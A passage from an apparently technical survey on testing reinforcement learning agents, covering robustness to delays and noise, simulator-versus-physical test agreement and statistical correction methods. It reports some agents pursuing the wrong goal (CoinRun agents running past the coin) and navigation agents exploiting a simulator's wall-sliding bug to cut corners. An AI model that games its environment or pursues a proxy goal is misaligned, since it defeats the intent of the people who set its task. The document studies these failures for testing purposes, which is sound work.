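It is hard to say which difficulty is the most damaging because their strengths have no common unit. For example, there is no way to tell whether a delay of nine steps is a bigger change than noise with a standard deviation of 1. At the hardest settings, D4PG struggled with every difficulty in the team's summary except extra observations. Even short delays in actions and observations hurt performance on all four tasks, so delays are probably the best candidates for the most damaging difficulty.

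The number of inputs did not predict difficulty well. The four-legged robot learned faster than the two-legged one, even though its observations contain 78 numbers and the two-legged robot's contain only 18. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to the four-legged robot's stability.

In most of these experiments, the agent trained with the difficulty already present, so the score measures whether an algorithm can learn to cope with it. A fuzzer tests an agent that has finished training, which can react quite differently. For example, late rewards have no effect on a policy that has stopped learning, but late observations might harm it more than they would harm a policy trained with the delay.

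One experiment did use a finished policy. The team trained D4PG without any added difficulty, then changed one physical property at a time, such as the length of the pole or the friction of the ground. The policy often failed completely. This test is much closer to training an agent in a simulator and then installing it on a machine with slightly different dimensions.

### When mild difficulties occur together

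Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also combined the difficulties at three levels. At the easy level, actions and observations each arrived three steps late, rewards arrived ten steps late, the noise was weak, and sensors occasionally froze or cut out for a single step. The agents had scored close to their best with each of these changes alone. The table gives D4PG's average scores with the changes combined, on a scale where about 1,000 is perfect.

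| | Pole on a cart | Two-legged robot | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added difficulty | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

The easy level reduced the four-legged robot's score by about a fifth and the humanoid's by almost nine tenths. With DMPO, the humanoid's score fell from 788 to about 1.

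Part of this drop occurs because the delays add up. If an observation arrives three steps late and the resulting action takes another three steps, the agent responds to every event six steps late. Six steps is the medium level for either delay alone, so the "easy" combination is harder than the easy level of either one. A tester who changed only one feature at a time would have concluded that all of these difficulties were harmless.

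### Natural video behind the game

Real camera images contain many details irrelevant to the task. In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) added such details to 16 Atari games by replacing the black background with videos of driving cars. The rules, actions and rewards stayed the same. They also ran four of the games with random noise in the background, to separate the effect of real images from the effect of any change.

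In those four games, agents did best with the black background, worse with noise and worst with video, though the size of the drop varied. In Amidar, two of the algorithms did almost as well with noise as with black but scored far lower with video. In Beamrider, every algorithm failed with both noise and video. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for real images, even though it is much easier to generate.

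The drop may be due to the images the agents received rather than to the agents themselves. The images were grayscale and 84 by 84 pixels, and a small ball could disappear against a bright car. Testing a stronger reference policy, or a person playing from the same images, would show whether the task was still possible.

The same change made surprisingly little difference to four simulated walking and swimming robots that received only camera images as input. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the policies ignored the images, so they replaced every image with pure noise. With two algorithms, the robots learned to move just as well as before. The policies had apparently learned a fixed pattern of movement that worked without any feedback.

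A tester who changed only the lighting or background would have concluded that these robots were perfectly robust. Giving an agent noise instead of images is an easy way to catch this mistake. If its score doesn't fall, the environment can't be used to test how well the agent sees.

### Moving the coin

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still crossed the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

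During training, "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward, so the scores could not show which one the agents had learned. The levels varied in other ways, and the agents coped with new arrangements of obstacles. A fuzzer that mutated only the obstacles would have missed the fault, however many levels it generated, because it would never have moved the coin.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this fault, which they call goal misgeneralization, from a loss of ability. Their formal definition compares two explanations of an episode τ:

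p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over policies d that pursue no goal

The weights η represent how plausible each goal or policy was beforehand. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the explanation with goals is more probable on average. For CoinRun, the team used simpler counts, classifying agents that died or got stuck as failures of ability and agents that reached the end without the coin as having pursued the wrong goal.

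Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even agents trained without this change missed the coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they had not ignored it entirely.

Agents showed similar faults in other games. In a maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Another agent learned to open chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned nothing.

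The check with a reference policy can also miss these faults. If the reference policy was trained on the same levels as the agent, it also runs past the coin, and the tester discards the case. The reference policy has to be trained on different levels, not just with a stronger algorithm.

### Thousands of simulated buildings

*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a less game-like task, controlling a building's heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Its 6,000 generated buildings run in EnergyPlus, a detailed simulator of how buildings gain and lose heat. Separate benchmark settings change the goal, the building's physics, the controls available to the agent, or the type of building, so a researcher can attribute a drop in performance to one of these changes.

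Taboga and colleagues studied changes in physics using 100 houses that differed in properties such as insulation. They compared specialist agents, each trained for one house, with general agents trained on other houses. The specialists did best by a clear margin. General agents did better when they also received facts about the house, such as its floor area and year of construction. All the agents usually kept the temperature near the target, but the general agents did badly in a few houses, which would not be visible from a good average.

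The comparison favoured the specialists. Every agent trained for 4 million steps, or about 154 simulated winters. A specialist spent them all in the house where it was tested, while a general agent could encounter at most about 160 of the 900 training houses. Longer training might narrow the gap.

Changing the season reversed the ranking of reinforcement learning agents and a conventional controller that reacts to the current temperature. The team trained agents for eight houses and compared them with the controller in winter and summer. With a constant target and no charge for energy, the agents beat the controller in all eight houses in one season, with a median error score 9 per cent of the controller's. In the other season they beat it in none, and their median error score was 323 per cent of the controller's. A benchmark that covered only one season would have given a misleading ranking.

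The same reward can also produce different behaviour in different buildings. When the reward heavily penalised energy use, the agent in a small office turned the system off, while temperatures in a medium-sized office hardly changed.

Building2Building is also fast, unlike most realistic simulators. Its simulator, EnergyPlus, takes about 0.021 milliseconds to compute a five-minute step for a house, so it can simulate a 90-day winter in about half a second. Simulating a ten-second drive in CARLA takes far longer. Fuzzers that need thousands of episodes are therefore practical for simulated houses, although a test in a real house would still take the whole winter.

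### Separating the agent from the environment

Two studies of agents for computer networks show how to find the cause of a drop in performance. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) describe each test by five components: the attack, the environment, what the agent observes, the agent itself and the rules it must follow. Their experiment changed only the observations, by writing out one simulated attack in three log formats. The attack had 11 events, five of them malicious.

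Two simple rule-based agents detected all five malicious steps in every format. But the osquery format puts a program and its network connection in separate rows, and there one agent identified the responsible program in only three of the five cases. The other agent, which differed only in joining the rows, identified it in all five. The team confirmed that every format contained the necessary information, so the missing join must have caused the drop. In a single additional run, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 found all five steps in the other formats but only one in osquery.

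Moving an agent to another simulator is harder if the two use different observations and actions. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) use one function, φ, to convert the new simulator's observations into the form the agent was trained on, and another, ψ, to convert the agent's chosen action into one the new simulator accepts. The table shows how often attack agents trained in the simulator CyberWheel won there and in a second simulator, NetSecGame.

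| Translation | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| None, with inputs and actions matched by position | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Hand-written φ and ψ | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Hand-written φ and ψ plus a learned encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

With the encoder, the agent did worse in CyberWheel and no better in NetSecGame. This narrowed the gap between the simulators from 51.7 to 15.3 percentage points, which Saika and colleagues count as a success. But an agent that lost every game in both simulators would have no gap. Studies of transfer should therefore report both scores, as this one does, and readers should look first at the score in the new environment.

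A poor result after a simulator swap may be due more to the translation than to the agent's skill. In CyberBattleSim, a simulator that differs more from CyberWheel, agents won none of 20 games with the hand-written translation and all 20 with the encoder.

### Running the same test twice

If a test's verdict changes in a new simulator, the tester needs to know how often verdicts changed in the old one before blaming the switch. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *SensoDat* (2024), a paper on a dataset of simulated driving tests, notes that drone tests behave differently from one simulation to the next. It also warns that a flaky failure may come from the test code alone, not from a bug in the system. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) cites a study by Amini, Naseri and Nejati of how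 flaky simulators affect tests of driving systems.

When Xu and colleagues re-ran the parking tests, about 60 per cent of the logged failures disappeared, partly because the agent had continued to learn, but only 2.0 per cent of all verdicts changed. Passes are so common in such tests that the share of changed verdicts can be reassuringly low even when most failures disappear. For a fuzzer, the useful figure is the share of its reported failures that occur again.

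If a start leads to failure with probability q, two runs from it give different verdicts with probability

2q(1 − q)

At q = 0.3, this is 42 per cent. Such a start may still reveal a real weakness. If the randomness comes from other drivers choosing their direction at a junction, real traffic has it too, and a 30 per cent risk of collision is alarming. If it comes from the timing of the simulator's own calculations, the failure may never happen on a road. Repeating the test gives an estimate of q but can't show which cause is responsible.

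### Running the same test in another simulator

Researchers repeat driving tests in a second simulator to see how much the results depend on which simulator they use. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Abdessalem and colleagues did this for driver-assistance systems with PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two simulators that model physics in detail.

A raw count of changed verdicts overstates the effect of such a swap, because some would have changed anyway. Suppose a start fails with probability q₁ in one simulator and q₂ in the other. The chance of different verdicts is then

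q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁)

Subtracting the average chance of disagreement between two runs in the same simulator leaves exactly

(q₁ − q₂)²

With q₁ = 0.2 and q₂ = 0.6, verdicts differ between the simulators 56 per cent of the time. Flakiness accounts for 40 percentage points of this and the swap for the other 16. If both probabilities are 0.5, half the verdicts differ even though the swap has no effect. A study that runs every test once in each simulator cannot separate flakiness from the effect of the swap. Running each test twice in each simulator is enough to estimate both across a large set of tests.

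Disagreement between simulators can also be useful. Biagiola, Stocco, Riccio and Tonella, in *Two is Better Than One* (2023), tested a lane-keeping system on generated roads in two general-purpose simulators, which they call digital siblings. They prioritized failures that occurred in both. The combination predicted failures on a digital twin (a virtual model of a particular vehicle) better than either simulator alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) continues this work.

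Counting only the failures that two simulators both report can remove most of the false ones. In the earlier example, one simulator reported 90 real failures and 198 false ones, so 31 per cent of the reported failures were real. If a second simulator is equally good and its errors are independent, both will report about 81 of the real failures but only about four of the false ones, which raises the share that is real to 95 per cent. This method misses the nine real failures that only the first simulator reported.

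But two simulators are unlikely to make fully independent errors, because they may use the same tyre model or leave out the same kinds of road damage. If half of each simulator's false failures also occur in the other, about 100 false failures remain, and only 45 per cent of the shared reports are real. Biagiola and colleagues' result does not show how large this problem is on a real road, because their digital twin is itself a simulation.

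### How strong the difficulty is in real use

A controlled experiment can show that a three-step delay causes a drop in performance, but the drop matters only if the real system has a similar delay. If a robot makes 50 decisions a second, the easy level's three-step delay lasts 60 milliseconds and the hard level's nine-step delay lasts 180. If engineers measure a delay of 20 milliseconds on the robot, even the easy level is too harsh. If they measure 200, even the hard level is too lenient. Engineers can get this measurement from tests on the physical system but not from the simulated experiment.

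The same setting can also be mild for one agent and severe for another. At the easy level, sensors have a 1 per cent chance of cutting out. If this applies to each observed number at every step, an agent that balances a pole using five numbers loses at least one in about 5 per cent of steps, while the humanoid agent, which uses 67, does so in about 49 per cent.

Matching the average strength of the noise may still not be enough, because simulated noise usually changes independently from one step to the next, whereas dirt on a lens stays in the same place for hours. This difference can matter a lot, as it did for the Amidar agents that coped with random noise but failed with video.

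Without measurements from the real system, a tester would have to try many strengths and combinations of disturbances. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' combined tests contain ten disturbances, which can occur in 45 pairs and, if each is either on or off, in 1,024 combinations. A few measurements can reduce this number a lot. For example, if the robot's sensors never freeze and its rewards play no part after training, eight disturbances and 256 combinations remain.

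## Experiments that repeat simulated tests on physical systems

A paired test runs the same scenario in simulation and on the physical system and compares the outcomes. It captures the combined effect of everything the simulator gets wrong, including errors nobody thought to look for. But physical runs are slow, so paired studies tend to be small. Most test driving programs or robots that learned by imitating people, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

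### Do simulated failures happen in reality?

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) took tests that had failed in a simulator and repeated them on a test track in California. In their scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road, then walks on. Three numbers define each test: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving program that uses neural networks to detect obstacles. The paper does not mention reinforcement learning.

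The team simulated 1,294 randomly drawn combinations of the three numbers. A run failed if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in about 2 per cent of cases. For the track tests, they chose two simulated failures (F), three passes with settings close to those of failures (M), and two clear passes (S). A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

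| Test | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Track runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
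| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

When the two simulated failures were repeated on the track, the car broke the safety rule in five of eight runs and hit the dummy in one of those five. These results are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 24 to 91 per cent, and that range is probably too narrow because the runs cover only two scenarios. The share of simulated failures that also happen in reality depends on how often the agent really fails, so the rate measured here would not apply to a better driving program.

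One track run isn't enough to tell whether a simulated failure is real. If a scenario leads to failure in 62.5 per cent of runs, a tester who tries it once has a 37.5 per cent chance of seeing a pass and wrongly dismissing the failure. With three runs, the chance that all of them pass falls to about 5 per cent.

A simulator can exaggerate failures in some kinds of tests but not in others. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale model car with its digital twin. Three neural networks, trained on recordings of human driving rather than by reinforcement learning, kept the car in its lane on an 11-metre track. The team trained a separate version of each network for each environment, so differences in the results could come from the networks as well as the environments.

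Stocco and colleagues ran 642 laps in pairs, with one lap of each pair in simulation and the other on a physical car. In 285 pairs, they degraded the camera images with effects such as blur, noise and fog. In the other 36, they added an adversarial pattern, a faint image computed to make the network steer the wrong way. These attacks were never more damaging on the physical car than in simulation. One network, Chauffeur, left the simulated road in 8 of 12 attacks but stayed on the real one in all 12. The researchers think real images vary too much for a pattern fitted to clean, predictable pixels to work reliably. A fuzzer that adjusts its inputs to exploit exact pixel values would presumably also produce many failures that don't occur on the physical system.

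### Failures that the simulator misses

Degraded images had the opposite effect. The simulated car completed the lap without leaving the road in 86 configurations, and the physical car failed in 25 of these (29 per cent). Of the 285 pairs, the outcome was equally severe in both environments in 58 per cent, worse in reality in 27 per cent and worse in simulation in 15 per cent.

The simulated car failed in 69 per cent of the degraded-image tests and the physical car in 72 per cent. These rates are close because 18 failures that occurred only in simulation largely offset the 25 that occurred only in reality. A simulator could therefore pass a check that compares only the two failure rates, like the one proposed by Zhao and colleagues, even though its results are wrong in about 15 per cent of tests. Some of the mismatched results may be due to chance, since each configuration ran only once in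 each environment.

In the track study, the car failed one of the 15 runs of cases it had passed in simulation, coming within 1.94 metres of the dummy compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Passes made up 98 per cent of the 1,294 simulated cases, so if the track results held for all of them, about 85 simulated passes would fail in reality, compared with about 16 of the 26 or so simulated failures. The figure of 85 is probably too high, because Fremont and colleagues chose three of their five passing cases for being close to failures, and none of the five runs of clear passes failed.

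### When the oracle looks

A simulator may also miss a failure because it checks the result at the wrong time. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, studied this in a real home with smart lights. In the main comparison, a fixed plan switched the lights on and off, so no trained agent chose the actions. All 240 trials passed in the simulator SimuHome. On the physical lights, the result depended on what the team checked:

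| Check | Physical trials that failed |
|---|---|
| Was the new state in place as soon as the command returned? | 240 of 240 |
| Did the software report the right state at the chosen moment? | 20 of 240 |
| Did a camera see the light in the right state at that moment? | 42 of 240 |
| Was the light in the right state after everything had settled? | 0 of 240 |

All 42 failures the camera recorded happened when the light was supposed to turn off and the check came within a quarter of a second of the command. An agent that acts on what it sees next may read the old state and repeat a command or draw a wrong conclusion, though the brief delay in the lamp itself harms nobody. When a language-model agent chose the commands, the camera recorded the same kind of brief failure in 12 of 32 trials.

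Adding a second simulator improved predictions for Biagiola and colleagues, but not for Zhan and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues compared the two simulators on 120 cases that could be judged by camera view in both. All 120 passed in both simulators, but the real light failed the check in 21, so requiring the simulators to agree would not have caught any of those failures.

The result comes from one home. At two other sites, the software never reported a wrong state in 200 trials, because the systems there waited for the device to confirm each command. The cameras at those sites were too slow to detect brief failures.

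### Where the differences come from

A physical test can differ from its simulated version because the tester set it up slightly differently, rather than because the simulator is wrong. On the test track, for example, a person started the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended, because the platform had no automatic trigger.

To separate differences caused by the dummy's timing from those caused by the simulator, Fremont and colleagues extracted the dummy's actual timing from recordings of four track runs and used it to simulate each run five more times. The real and simulated cars still followed different paths. On a scale where 1 means that two paths are a metre apart throughout, they differed by 0.9 to 1.4, while repeated simulations differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4. Much of the difference therefore came from the simulator. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly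 because the simulator did not capture the effect of a slight slope.

The team also looked for the cause of each of the six failures on the track. They attributed four to the planning software because it kept switching between yielding and going first. In the run with the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

The model car's steering commands had statistically indistinguishable distributions in simulation and in the physical world, but the physical car followed a less smooth path. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisier images and the delay between a command and the movement of the wheels may have caused this. Someone who tested only the network would have concluded that the behaviour carried over.

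Physical tests also need instruments to determine whether the system passed. The model car could not measure its distance from the centre of the lane, so the team trained another neural network to estimate it from camera images. The network's average error was 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide, which is accurate enough to tell whether the car has left the road, except when the car is close to the edge.

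Track tests also take a lot of labor. Eight people needed half a day to set up the pedestrian scenario and another half day to complete about 25 runs. The equipment also limited the choice of scenarios. The team left out simulated failures in which the pedestrian set off late because these were harder to stage.

### Correlation and rank violation

Instead of checking single scenarios, a tester may want to know whether a simulator can identify the best of several agents. Researchers then compare each agent's average score in simulation with its average score in reality. Suppose three agents have these success rates:

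| Agent | Simulation | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. With x for the simulated scores, y for the real ones, and a bar for the average,

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

The simulated scores average 0.7 and differ from that average by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. The real scores average 0.5 and differ from it by 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. The products of the paired differences add up to 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.13, which is the numerator of r. The squared differences add up to 0.14 for each set, so the denominator is √(0.14 × 0.14) = 0.14, and r = 0.13 / 0.14 ≈ 0.93.

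That is a high correlation, yet the simulator ranks A first when B is really better. The mean maximum rank violation measures how serious such mistakes are. For each agent, the tester finds the other agents that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real difference between their scores and its own, and then averages these differences over all agents. A and B are in the wrong order and really differ by 0.1, while C is ranked correctly, so the result is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) / 3 = 0.067. If B's real success rate were 0.61, the result would be only 0.007, because choosing the wrong agent would hardly matter.

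A third measure, the Spearman correlation, applies the Pearson formula to the ranks instead of the scores. It is 0.5 here and would stay at 0.5 if B's rate were 0.61.

None of these measures shows whether the simulated failure rates are correct. Agent A, for example, fails 10 per cent of the time in simulation and 40 per cent in reality. The measures also ignore which starting conditions lead to failure, so a simulator could have a perfect correlation even if every failure it reported were false. A good correlation helps a developer choose between agents, but does little to help them tell which failures found by a fuzzer are real.

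### Navigation agents that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, used reinforcement learning to train nine navigation agents in the simulator Habitat, then installed them on a small wheeled robot. The test room measured 6.5 by 10 metres and contained cardboard obstacles. The team scanned it to make a virtual copy and ran every agent 45 times in the real room and 45 times in the copy, for a total of 810 runs. The physical runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

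The experiments used two scores, success and path efficiency. An episode was a success if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal in at most 200 steps. Path efficiency also accounted for the route, so a robot that took a long detour to the goal scored lower than one that went directly.

With the settings of a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.18 for success and 0.60 for path efficiency. The correlation for success was low partly because all but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, so their simulated scores could not predict the large differences between them in reality.

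The team also found an error in the simulator's physics. When a simulated robot drove into a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. The simulator also measured each slide as a straight line, even if that line passed through an obstacle. The agents had learned to use this to cut corners, and some of their paths were shorter than the best possible route.

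Kadian and colleagues then tried different simulator settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had no sliding and no random error. It raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for path efficiency, and reduced the number of agent pairs ranked in the wrong order by path efficiency from 9 to 5 out of 36.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because the team chose the settings and measured the improvement on the same physical runs. The correlations are also imprecise because they come from only nine agents. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.4 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844, and about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18. But sliding is a known physical error, so switching it off would be sensible even without the higher correlation.

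The paper also lists each agent's path efficiency in simulated copies of other buildings, such as homes and offices. In a rough check, these scores correlate with the real laboratory scores at about 0.74 with sliding and 0.24 without it. So the improved settings predicted the real scores better from the copy of the test room but apparently worse from the copies of other buildings. With nine agents this may be chance, and a furnished home poses different problems from a room with cardboard boxes. Even so, a high correlation in one scanned room does not show that the simulator is reliable for other places.

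Sliding clearly inflated the simulated scores, but it's not clear that it made the agents worse on the real robot. Under the competition settings, the simulator overestimated the path efficiency of the three agents trained with sliding by 0.16, and that of the six trained without it by 0.08. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but in the real room the agents trained with sliding had an average path efficiency of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those trained without it. The two groups also differed in the random error added during training.

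### Robot arms in 2026

More recent paired studies often use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using five such models and nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 physical runs. The team fine-tuned the models on human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. They changed one aspect of the tasks at a time and checked whether the models ranked in the same order in each simulator as on the real robot.

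| Simulator | Spearman, changed images | Spearman, changed layout | Spearman, changed wording | Spearman, new objects | Average rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.128 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.030 |

REALM did best on average, but no simulator was best for every kind of change. VLA-Arena ranked the models exactly as the real tests did when the wording changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the images changed. A tester therefore needs a separate correlation for each kind of change, and even these are uncertain with so few models. A random ranking of five models would have a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more with the real ranking about 12 per cent of the time.

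The simulators also differed in which changes reduced success the most. On the real robot, new objects reduced it the most, followed by a changed layout. In VLA-Arena, a changed layout reduced success much more than new objects did. A fuzzer in that simulator would probably concentrate on layouts and run too few tests with new objects, the robot's main weakness.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports closer agreement for its own system, which builds a simulated scene from a single video of a real one. Over seven tasks, the Pearson correlation averaged 0.911 and the rank violation averaged 0.018. The robot models had again learned from demonstrations. Three of the tasks involved only three models each, and unrelated scores for three models correlate above 0.9 about 14 per cent of the time. The result is promising, but it needs confirmation from a team that did not build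 the system.

Training in a simulator can make later tests in it less reliable. Before training on data from SimFoundry, one model succeeded in 30 per cent of simulated runs and 28 per cent of real ones. Afterwards, it succeeded in 61 per cent of simulated runs and 46 per cent of real ones, so the improvement was 13 percentage points larger in simulation than on the real robot. Testing in a different simulator from the one used for training would reduce this problem, as long as the two do not have the same errors.

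A little training in the test simulator may improve the ranking of models. In REALM, the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875 after the team fine-tuned the models on a few simulated demonstrations. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator reproduced the models' real weaknesses less accurately than with no fine-tuning, possibly because the models had memorised the simulated tasks. Fine-tuning also changes the network under test, so a safety tester would have to show that the original network fails in the same situations.

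### Does a more detailed simulator predict better?

Adding detail to a simulator may not make its results more reliable. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Truong, Rudolph and colleagues that states its finding in its title, *Rethinking Sim2Real: Lower Fidelity Simulation Leads to Higher Sim2Real Transfer in Navigation*. Truong had also worked on the study of the sliding robots.

Two plausible reasons for such a result are that a simple simulator runs faster, so an agent can practise more in the same time, and that it contains fewer inaccurate details that the agent could learn to rely on. For example, if the foot friction in a detailed model of a robot's legs is wrong, an agent may learn a way of walking that works only in the simulator. An agent trained with a simple model that just moves the body forward can't make this mistake.

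"Transfer" in the title refers to how well agents trained in simulation work in reality, not how well simulated tests predict real performance. A simulator that doesn't model a robot's legs might be excellent for teaching the robot to find its way round a building, but it could never reveal that the robot trips on carpets. So the finding is a reason not to equate detail with good training, but it doesn't show that simple simulators are better for finding failures.

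However, some evidence from the sliding study does concern testing. The team used motion-capture measurements to model random errors in the robot's movements. This should have made the simulator more realistic, because no real robot moves exactly as commanded. Yet simulated and real results correlated most strongly with the random error switched off. Kadian and colleagues conclude that their error model may not match real conditions. Adding a realistic-looking feature can therefore make a simulator less predictive if the feature's values are wrong.

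Other details did matter, as the correlation fell by 23 per cent when the team removed 5 per cent of the triangles that made up the scanned room. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* also argues for realistic simulators. Its team replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other objects, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. They conclude that the differences between simulators come from fidelity rather than from small differences in the tasks. The experiment makes the task differences a less likely explanation, but it doesn't test fidelity itself, which would require making one simulator more or less realistic while keeping everything else the same.

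"More realistic" is therefore too vague a goal for a test environment. A better rule would be to add a feature only if it improves predictions of physical runs that weren't used to set it up. Under this rule, a tester would switch off sliding, keep the detailed scan, and leave out the error model until better measurements were available.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

A tester who has paired runs can correct the simulator's failure rate instead of hoping that it is accurate. This is the problem that Badithela, Snyder and colleagues take up in *Reliable and scalable robot policy evaluation with imperfect simulators* (2025), which Ranawaka and colleagues cite. The basic statistical method is simple. The tester runs N scenarios in simulation only and n further scenarios both in simulation and in reality, and calculates

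real failure rate ≈ (simulated failure rate in the N runs) + (average of real − simulated in the n pairs)

In each pair, a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. The first term is precise but biased, and the second corrects the bias. The variance of the estimate is approximately

(variance of simulated outcomes) / N + (variance of real − simulated) / n

Suppose 5 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs end in failure. The tester then runs 100 pairs, in which the simulated agent fails 5 times and the real one 7 times. The corrected estimate is 5 + 2 = 7 per cent. Its precision depends on whether the failures occur in the same scenarios:

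| | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 3 pairs | 5 pairs |
| Only the simulated agent fails | 2 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Only the real agent fails | 4 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Estimated real failure rate | 7% ± 4.8 points | 7% ± 2.8 points |

The physical runs alone would give 7 per cent ± 5.0 points, so the 10,000 runs in simulator 1 add almost nothing. Simulator 2 is worth much more, because a tester would need about 330 physical runs to reach the same precision without it. Both simulators have the same overall failure rate, so only the paired runs reveal which is more useful. (With so few differing pairs, these margins are rough, and a safety case would need an exact method.)

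The simulated and physical versions of the model car had different verdicts in about 15 per cent of the tests with degraded images. At that rate of disagreement, unlimited simulation would reduce the number of physical runs needed by roughly a quarter.

The tester has to either sample the paired scenarios at random from the operating distribution or reweight them to match it. The seven track scenarios aren't a random sample, because the team chose them for their simulated outcomes, and neither is a fuzzer's list of failures.

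A tester who wants to find failures rather than estimate their rate can use the simulator to decide which physical runs to do first. Stocco and colleagues tested this on the 86 configurations that had passed in simulation. They measured the network's uncertainty by running it many times on each image, with random parts of the network switched off, and checking how much the steering varied. The 42 configurations with high uncertainty included 21 of the 25 that failed in physical runs. Skipping the other 44 would have saved about half the physical runs but missed 4 failures, or 16 per cent of the total. The paper's figure of 5 per cent for missed failures is a share of all 86 configurations.

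Zhan and colleagues used physical runs to predict where simulated passes would fail. For each kind of check and action, they estimated the risk as

(k + ½) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of passes that they had repeated physically and k is the number that failed. They then predicted the results of 132 new trials in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. In all 11 sessions, these estimates were more accurate than ones that ignored the type of action. But in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting, an even simpler method did better, a table of how long each device had taken to respond. If conditions are stable, measuring the physical devices may be more useful than a general model of the simulator's errors.

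None of these methods removes the need for physical runs when failures are rare. Suppose 100 random pairs include no case in which the simulated agent passes and the real one fails. By the rule of three from medical trials, such cases could still make up as much as 3 per cent of all scenarios. Even a million simulated runs without a failure would not lower that limit. To show that the simulator misses failures in fewer than one scenario in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 physical runs without a miss, which would take more than three years at 25 runs a day.

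## Evidence from deployed agents and field data

An agent in daily use produces far more real episodes than a test track with 25 runs a day. One of the fullest accounts describes a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee, where agents trained by reinforcement learning have set the speed limits on electronic signs since March 2024. Agents have also controlled cooling at two commercial sites and steered high-altitude balloons.

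### Speed limits on a motorway

*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 67 speed limit signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24. Each sign is an agent, and all use the same policy. Every 30 seconds, a sign receives the speed and density of traffic at its own sensor and at the next one upstream, and the limit chosen for the next sign downstream. It then selects a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. The aim is to slow drivers gradually before they reach a queue.

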